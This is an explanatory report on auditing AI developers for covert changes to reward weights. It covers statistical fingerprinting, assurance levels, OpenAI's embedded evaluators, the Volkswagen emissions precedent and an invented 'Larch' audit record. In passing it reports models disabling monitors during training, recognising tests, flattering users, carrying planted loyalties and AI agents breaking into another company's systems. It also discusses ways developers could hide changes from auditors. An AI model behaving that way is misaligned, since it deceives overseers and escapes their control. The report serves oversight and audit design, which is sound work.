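Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures. For example, an auditor could ask the tested model and the public service to name a colour, 400 times each. If the tested model answers "blue" 160 times and the public service 200 times, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The auditor should first rule out differences in system prompts and sampling settings. The auditor should also use ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't send the auditor's requests to the tested model instead.

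This works well for catching a replacement of the whole model. It's much weaker against a small change aimed at one politician, which could leave the model's colour preferences unchanged. A fingerprint of the weights would catch even the smallest edit to them, but the enclave's published image also has to include the system prompt and any screening classifiers.

### What each statement gives away

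Apollo Research distinguishes between diffuse secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, and concentrated ones, which someone can pass on in a few sentences. A developer can protect diffuse secrets by keeping auditors on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. That doesn't work for concentrated secrets, because auditors can carry them away in memory. For those, developers usually rely on non-disclosure agreements.

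| What changes hands | Who could lose | What a recipient could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients alone | Developer | Very little |
| Reward rule and grader rubrics | Developer | Copy the training method |
| Chains of thought, in bulk | Developer | Train a competing model to imitate them |
| Detailed results by topic | Developer and public | Look for the subjects on which safeguards are weakest |
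| Test questions | Auditor | Train the model to pass |

Reward coefficients mean little without the graders and the reward rule, which contain most of the trade secrets. A list of coefficients is therefore fairly safe to publish, but it also tells an auditor little.

Behavioural results reveal less than reward coefficients about how the developer trained the model, but the test questions are harder to protect. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can record every question the first time an auditor asks it. An auditor without an enclave should therefore assume that used questions are no longer secret and write new ones for the next test.

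### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. The table lists the evidence most relevant to a change in rewards and the proposal's cost estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Level | Relevant evidence | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interface access; company statements about training | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
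| 2 | Samples of training logs and data; staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access to models and training data; logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

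Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Neither level is designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors, so an executive who had secretly ordered a re-weighting would have a good chance of getting past both. The researchers thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

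### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations on 16 November 2026. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The blog thezvi quotes the terms at length. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

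Apollo Research's task is the closest to an audit of rewards. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, whether such behaviour appears in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo is due to receive relevant code and data, reinforcement learning transcripts with the available reasoning and rewards, and access to intermediate copies of models.

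With that material, an auditor can directly examine what training encouraged. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and quietly disables a monitor in two of the attempts. If those two received above-average rewards, training probably made the behaviour more likely, whatever the developer intended. The same method could show whether answers that favoured a particular company received higher rewards than other answers. The auditor would need the rewards and the rules for turning them into updates, but often not the individual coefficients.

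Apollo and OpenAI disagree about how much Apollo will see. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

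An audit limited to reinforcement learning could miss the source of covert re-prioritization. Lamerton and Roger, for example, used example conversations rather than rewards to train a model to be loyal to a politician.

The assessors also have limited contact with staff. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with employees who aren't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responds that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The restriction could be serious, because the person most likely to reveal a changed reward may be an employee who disliked being told to change it.

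### Who decides what to publish?

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch them work and barring them from working at two companies at once.

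Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports. That is an improvement on some earlier practice, since METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

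Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

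These rules affect the two kinds of statement differently. An assessor can publish a refusal rate without revealing how the developer achieved it. But the assessor may have to describe a reward rule to show that it changed. The developer can legitimately call that description confidential, in which case readers might get the conclusion without the evidence.

Commercial pressure could also influence reports that nobody formally censors. METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it.

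### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of a model's priorities. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document "what the model is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. For models that pose systemic risk, it also requires evaluation results. The Act therefore covers both kinds of statement, at least in outline, but it doesn't clearly require reward coefficients, and a company might try to comply with a sentence about helpful and safe answers. Providers also give the documentation to regulators on request, not to the public.

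The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws do not include declaring what a model was trained to optimize. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits could give an outsider a reason to ask about training objectives.

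Voluntary disclosure has become less common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also withheld information they had previously published. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how many of the test questions a model was trained on.

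## What would a combined attestation contain, and what would it catch?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to outline what a model is designed to optimize and how it performs in tests. US vehicle-emissions rules require car makers to provide detailed equivalents of both. Volkswagen cheated under those rules for years, so its case is the nearest thing to a test of a combined system against a company that lies.

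### A precedent from car emissions

Before selling a new vehicle model in the US, a manufacturer must apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a certificate. Under the current rule, in eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, the application must list all the test results. It must also list every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design, including software, that senses something such as speed or temperature and uses it to adjust the emission controls. The manufacturer must justify each device and explain why it isn't a defeat device, which is one that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason such as preventing damage to the vehicle. EPA's *Information requirements* (2011) imposed the same two duties while Volkswagen was certifying its diesel cars.

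Diesel engines have a trade-off rather like the one between helpfulness and harm. Adjusting an engine for better fuel economy raises its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), as the Congressional Research Service explains. In its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers could not design a diesel that both met the new NOx limit and appealed to enough customers. Instead they wrote software that detected the official tests, whose driving patterns were public. The cars met the limit during tests, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls, and NOx sometimes rose to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen described its emission controls to regulators in detail but left out this software.

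Road measurements exposed the problem. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on a hilly rural route. In the official laboratory test, the first two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* gives the limit for the Volkswagen Jetta as 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

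The study could show the discrepancy but not its cause. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, and its employees gave false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical issues. In March 2015 California's regulator approved a larger diesel engine a day after staff from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, said the engine didn't have the same problem, but it also contained a defeat device. In August 2015, after regulators had threatened not to certify the next year's cars, an employee disobeyed instructions and began to reveal the cause, telling California's regulator that some cars treated emissions differently during tests.

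The following month, EPA and California accused the company of cheating with about 482,000 cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, the Department of Justice announced.

Neither the disclosure nor the official test caught Volkswagen, but both became useful once somebody had measured the emissions independently. The laboratory results showed that the cars could meet the limit, which made the road results hard to excuse. The applications gave prosecutors a record of what the company had told regulators.

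AI auditors would have a harder job than emissions regulators in several ways. NOx is measured in grams, but favouritism has no agreed unit, and an auditor needs a judge to recognize it. Volkswagen's excess emissions were so large and so common that testing three cars was enough to find them, while a model that favours one politician in one conversation in 100,000 would pass almost any test. People wrote the defeat device and could explain it, but a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. The EPA can refuse to certify a car, while an outside AI auditor can usually only refuse to sign the attestation.

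### A specimen record

Every name and figure in the example record below is invented. A developer is about to replace a model called Larch 4.0 with Larch 4.1. The first table covers the reward components.

| Component and version | Coefficient | Spread among answers to one prompt | Effective weight, 4.0 | Effective weight, 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model 7.1 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
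| Safety grader 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy grader 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Length penalty 1.0, per 1,000 words | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The effective weights assume that the components are uncorrelated and that the developer uses GRPO. Under Liu and colleagues' GDPO, the same coefficients would give effective weights of 0.70, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.14. The developer therefore has to record the order of the steps. A few lines can be enough, as in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions using a search engine and sets out the steps of its GDPO training.

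The second table covers the rest of the training set-up.

| Field | Larch 4.0 | Larch 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Weighted total, in groups of 8 answers | Weighted total, in groups of 8 answers |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Realized KL at the end of training | 10.9 nats per answer | 11.4 nats per answer |
| Training prompts, and share that are risky | 220,000; 10.0% | 225,000; 10.4% |
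| Runs started, and runs discarded | 3; 2 | 3; 2 |
| Declared conditional behaviours | 2 | 2 |
| Expiry | 31 October 2026 | 31 January 2027, or the next material change |

Realized KL is how far the model moved from its reference model, measured in nats (natural-log units). If it doubled while β stayed the same, the auditor would look for another cause, such as a longer training run.

The conditional behaviours are equivalent to a car maker's list of auxiliary devices. They might include one stricter policy for users who seem to be under 18 and another for accounts flagged as high-risk. An auditor who finds the model behaving differently in any other situation knows that the developer didn't declare it. The expiry date follows advice from Brundage and colleagues, who want each certificate to name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it covers, and to lapse when these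 change materially.

The change log's columns come from the notice that car makers must send the EPA when they alter a model already in production. The notice must describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on emissions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Stated reason | Predicted effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Helpfulness model 7.0 to 7.1 | 40,000 new human comparisons | Helpfulness up 0.02 |
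| 2 September | Safety grader 3.1 to 3.2 | Clearer wording on defamation | None |
| 19 September | 5,000 new medical prompts, 1,400 of them risky | Too many refusals of medical questions | Medical refusals down 0.3 points |

The last table gives the operating points, with targets taken from Larch 4.0's declaration. The developer ran one set of tests, and an outside laboratory ran the other on questions the developer had never seen. Each set used 2,200 prompts for each of the two overall rates, 1,000 for each topic and 500 for each named actor. The ranges after the results are 90% confidence intervals.

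| Measure | Target and tolerance band | Developer's test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 5% (3–7%) | 5.3% (4.5–6.1%) | 5.9% (5.1–6.7%) |
| Complies with harmful requests | 2% (0–3%) | 2.1% (1.6–2.6%) | 2.4% (1.9–2.9%) |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, from 1 to 4 | 3.5 (3.4–3.6) | 3.52 (3.49–3.55) | 3.49 (3.46–3.52) |
| Refuses harmless medical requests | 6% (4–8%) | 6.1% (4.9–7.3%) | 5.8% (4.6–7.0%) |
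| Refuses harmless cybersecurity requests | 8% (5–11%) | 8.2% (6.8–9.6%) | 8.7% (7.2–10.2%) |
| Refuses to criticize Politician A | 4% (1–7%) | 3.6% (2.2–5.0%) | 4.2% (2.7–5.7%) |
| Refuses to criticize Company B | 4% (1–7%) | 4.6% (3.1–6.1%) | **11.6% (9.2–14.0%)** |
| Refuses to criticize the developer | 4% (1–7%) | 3.8% (2.4–5.2%) | 4.4% (2.9–5.9%) |

An enclave like the one Schnabl and colleagues built could sign the held-out results.

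### Reconciling coefficients with behaviour

The auditor now has to decide whether each half of the record has changed. A measured behaviour counts as unchanged if its whole confidence interval lies inside the tolerance band, and as changed if the whole interval lies outside. If the interval crosses the edge of the band, the auditor runs more prompts. The coefficient half counts as unchanged if the coefficients, the reward rule and β all match the last declaration and no effective weight has moved by more than 0.05. That threshold is a guess that auditors would have to adjust with experience.

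| Coefficients | Behaviour | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Recalculates a sample of rewards, tries some new names and topics, and signs if nothing turns up |
| Changed | Unchanged | Finds out whether the new coefficient only offsets a new scale. If it doesn't, asks who wanted it and why, and tests whatever that component rewards before signing |
| Unchanged | Changed | Withholds the signature, rules out faults in the test, then searches the graders, prompts, training data and system prompt |
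| Changed | Changed | Compares the shift with the effect predicted in the change log, and signs a new declaration only if the logged change explains all of it |

When the coefficients have changed but the measured behaviour has not, the auditor would often be right to sign at once, since users would notice no difference. Halving the length weight, for example, barely changed Liu and colleagues' model. But the tests may not cover the behaviour that changed, and even a failed attempt to alter a model's priorities is evidence about its developers.

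When both the coefficients and the measured behaviour have changed, the developer must have logged its prediction before anyone ran the tests. Otherwise it could write an explanation to fit whatever the auditor found. Suppose the developer announces that it will cut the safety coefficient from 0.8 to 0.6 and predicts that refusals of harmless requests will fall from 5% to 4%. Those refusals do fall to 4%, but refusals to criticize Company B rise to 12%. The announced cut explains the general fall but not the rise, so the auditor should treat the rise as a separate, unexplained change.

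### From alarm to finding

Larch 4.1 has the same coefficients as Larch 4.0, but it refused 58 of the laboratory's 500 requests to criticize Company B. The auditor withholds the signature and first checks the test by giving both versions 500 new questions about Company B. Larch 4.0 refuses 20 and Larch 4.1 refuses 61. People read all 81 refusals and agree with the AI judge on 79, so errors by the judge don't explain the increase.

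The auditor then puts the names of ten other companies into the same questions. Larch 4.1 refuses 4.3% of these, which means its behaviour favours Company B and not businesses in general. Without the system prompt or the screening classifiers, it still refuses about 12% of the questions about Company B, so the cause must be in the trained model. The developer's test missed this because it used requests for general criticism, whereas the laboratory asked about specific complaints, such as a product recall.

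The change log lists three changes that could be the cause, which are new prompts, a new version of the helpfulness model and a new version of the safety grader. The prompts are an unlikely cause because they are all medical. The two versions of the helpfulness model give similar scores to stored answers about Company B. The new safety grader, however, gives much lower scores to answers that criticize Company B. Across 600 such stored answers, the average score falls from 0.82 to 0.41, while for answers that criticize other companies it falls only from 0.81 to 0.80. Company B appeared in about one training response in a thousand, too few to affect the overall spread of the grader's scores or its effective weight.

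In the new rubric, the auditor finds an added instruction for the grader to mark down unproven allegations, with three examples that all concern Company B. To confirm the cause, the auditor restarts training from the last checkpoint saved before 2 September, three times with each rubric. Refusals to criticize Company B average 4% with the old rubric and 11% with the new one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies get a chance to correct factual errors and add context, and that auditors document the response. Here, the engineer who edited the rubric explains that the examples came from a letter from Company B's lawyers.

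The auditor reports that the edit roughly tripled refusals to criticize Company B and that the developer's logged prediction of no effect was wrong. The evidence doesn't show that anyone meant to favour the company. The edit is still a covert re-prioritization, because the developer logged it as a change of wording and never declared that it favoured anyone. The developer restores the old rubric, retrains the model and applies again.

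The coefficients alone would have revealed nothing here, and with behavioural tests alone the auditor couldn't have traced the favouritism to the rubric.

### Which changes would show up?

In this table, E marks judgements based on evidence from an experiment or a real incident, and R marks those based on reasoning. The combined column is for an auditor who also gets the supporting records listed in the last column.

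| Change | Coefficients alone | Behaviour alone | Combined | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weight | Yes (R) | Sometimes (E) | Yes (R) | Configuration log and effective weights |
| Rescaled reward | No (R) | If the shift is large (E) | Yes (R) | Spread of each component's scores |
| Replaced grader | No (R) | If the tests cover what it newly rewards (R) | Probably (R) | Both graders' scores for the same answers |
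| Added reward signal | Yes (R) | Not reliably (E) | Probably (R) | Tests for the obvious way to overdo it |
| Altered prompt mix | No (R) | Broad shifts only (R) | Probably (R) | Prompts by topic and named actor |
| Later fine-tuning | No (R) | Broad shifts only (R) | Probably (R) | Register of all training after the declared run, and fingerprint of the released model |
| Rare conditional loyalty | No (R) | Rarely (E) | Probably not (R) | Samples of all training data |

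The evidence for new weights comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that lowering the length weight clearly changed their models' behaviour under one reward rule and barely changed it under another. The evidence for rescaled rewards comes from the translation model that stopped writing Japanese, although under GDPO rescaling would cause no change to catch. The evidence for added signals comes from the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users.

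The evidence is most discouraging for rare loyalties. Behavioural audits mostly missed the one that Lamerton and Roger planted, and the combined record would probably do little better, because planting it involved no reward. Their AI monitor did find poisoned conversations in the training data, so samples of that data are worth adding to the record.

Every judgement in the combined column is an inference, because no published audit appears to have used a record like this one. Most of the experimental evidence comes from models far smaller than those of the leading companies.

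### Would constant retuning cause false alarms?

Developers change their training often. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, and smaller changes are far more frequent. If every change triggered a full audit, auditors would spend most of their time on harmless edits, and developers would soon stop logging changes honestly. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new certificate.

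The emissions rules again offer a usable pattern, in which a bad first result leads to more testing before anyone decides on a penalty. Manufacturers must test cars that customers are already driving. If emissions reach 1.30 times the standard in at least half the cars tested from a group, the manufacturer must run a second round on at least ten cars. It can stop after five if those five average below 75% of the standard and none exceeds the full standard.

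An AI auditor could do something similar. Software would check every logged change, an unusual result would trigger a test of the affected topics, and the full record would be due only when the developer released a new model. For an edited grader, the software could rescore a stored set of answers with the old and new versions, which should take minutes. In the Larch case, this would have exposed the problem on 2 September if the stored answers had included some about Company B.

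### Can a developer hide inside the bands?

Tolerance bands leave some room for drift, but comparing each release with the original declaration limits how much can accumulate over time. A subtler problem is that many small shifts can all be in the same direction.

Suppose Larch refuses 5.2% of requests to criticize each of 20 politicians from one party and 2.8% for each of 20 from another. With 500 prompts per politician, every result and its interval fall within the band of 1% to 7%, so the auditor would sign. But if the auditor pools the results, each party has 10,000 prompts, and the gap of 2.4 percentage points is nearly nine times its standard error, too large to plausibly be due to chance. The declaration should therefore set bands for differences between groups as well as for each name. The auditor should choose the groups in advance to avoid false alarms.

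### Do targets invite training to the test?

Volkswagen's software worked because the official driving patterns were public. An auditor can avoid this weakness by publishing the target and the band but keeping the questions secret. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. They suggest adding canary data to the test, which is distinctive material that would later reveal whether a model had trained on it.

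Comparing the specimen's two columns of results also helps. If a model does much better on the developer's questions than on the laboratory's, either it was trained on something close to the developer's test or, as with Company B, the developer's questions were too easy.

Training towards a target can be acceptable. If a developer cannot see the test questions, the surest way to get a 5% refusal rate on them is to build a model that refuses about 5% of such requests in general, which is what the developer promised. But the model can get worse in ways the target doesn't measure, such as giving vague answers that don't count as refusals, so the specimen also grades helpfulness. These measures help little if the model can tell that it is being tested, so the auditor also needs measurements from real use.

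### Is it too expensive?

Running the tests costs very little. The held-out test has 7,900 prompts, so if each used 500 tokens at an assumed $20 per million tokens, it would cost $79. Nearly all the expense is paying people to write the questions, read disputed answers and investigate alarms.

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model itself with audits of the surrounding technical systems and of the company's governance. They judge that model audits cost the most, go out of date fastest and delay releases the most. Combining all three costs even more, but they consider it the most resilient option because one audit can reveal or make up for a weakness in another. These ratings are qualitative and don't include prices.

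Independent measurement can be cheap compared with what it uncovers. The West Virginia University team that tested the diesel cars received about $69,000 for the project, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). That figure excludes the regulators' own tests and months of questions, and an AI audit that raised serious concerns would have similar follow-up costs.

### A cheaper version

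To save money, a developer and an auditor should cut back on inspecting records before cutting back on keeping them, because nobody can recreate a training log that the developer never made. US emissions rules do this for some paperwork. Manufacturers must keep records for eight years but hand over much of the detail only when EPA asks, normally within 15 business days.

In a cheaper scheme, the developer would write the full training record for every release and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. The auditor would run held-out tests of the two overall rates and of five names drawn from a secret list of 50. They would open the record only if a result fell outside its band or if a lottery picked that release, which would have a one-in-four chance of being chosen.

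This would save most of the expert time, but it would catch less. If Company B were on the list, the auditor would have a 10% chance of testing it in any one release. Over four releases the chance would rise to 40% if no name came up twice, but by then the model would have been protecting the company for months. The auditor would also check the developer's predictions against the results only in the releases whose records they opened. An insider who halved a coefficient without moving any tested behaviour out of its band would have a 75% chance of going unnoticed in that release.
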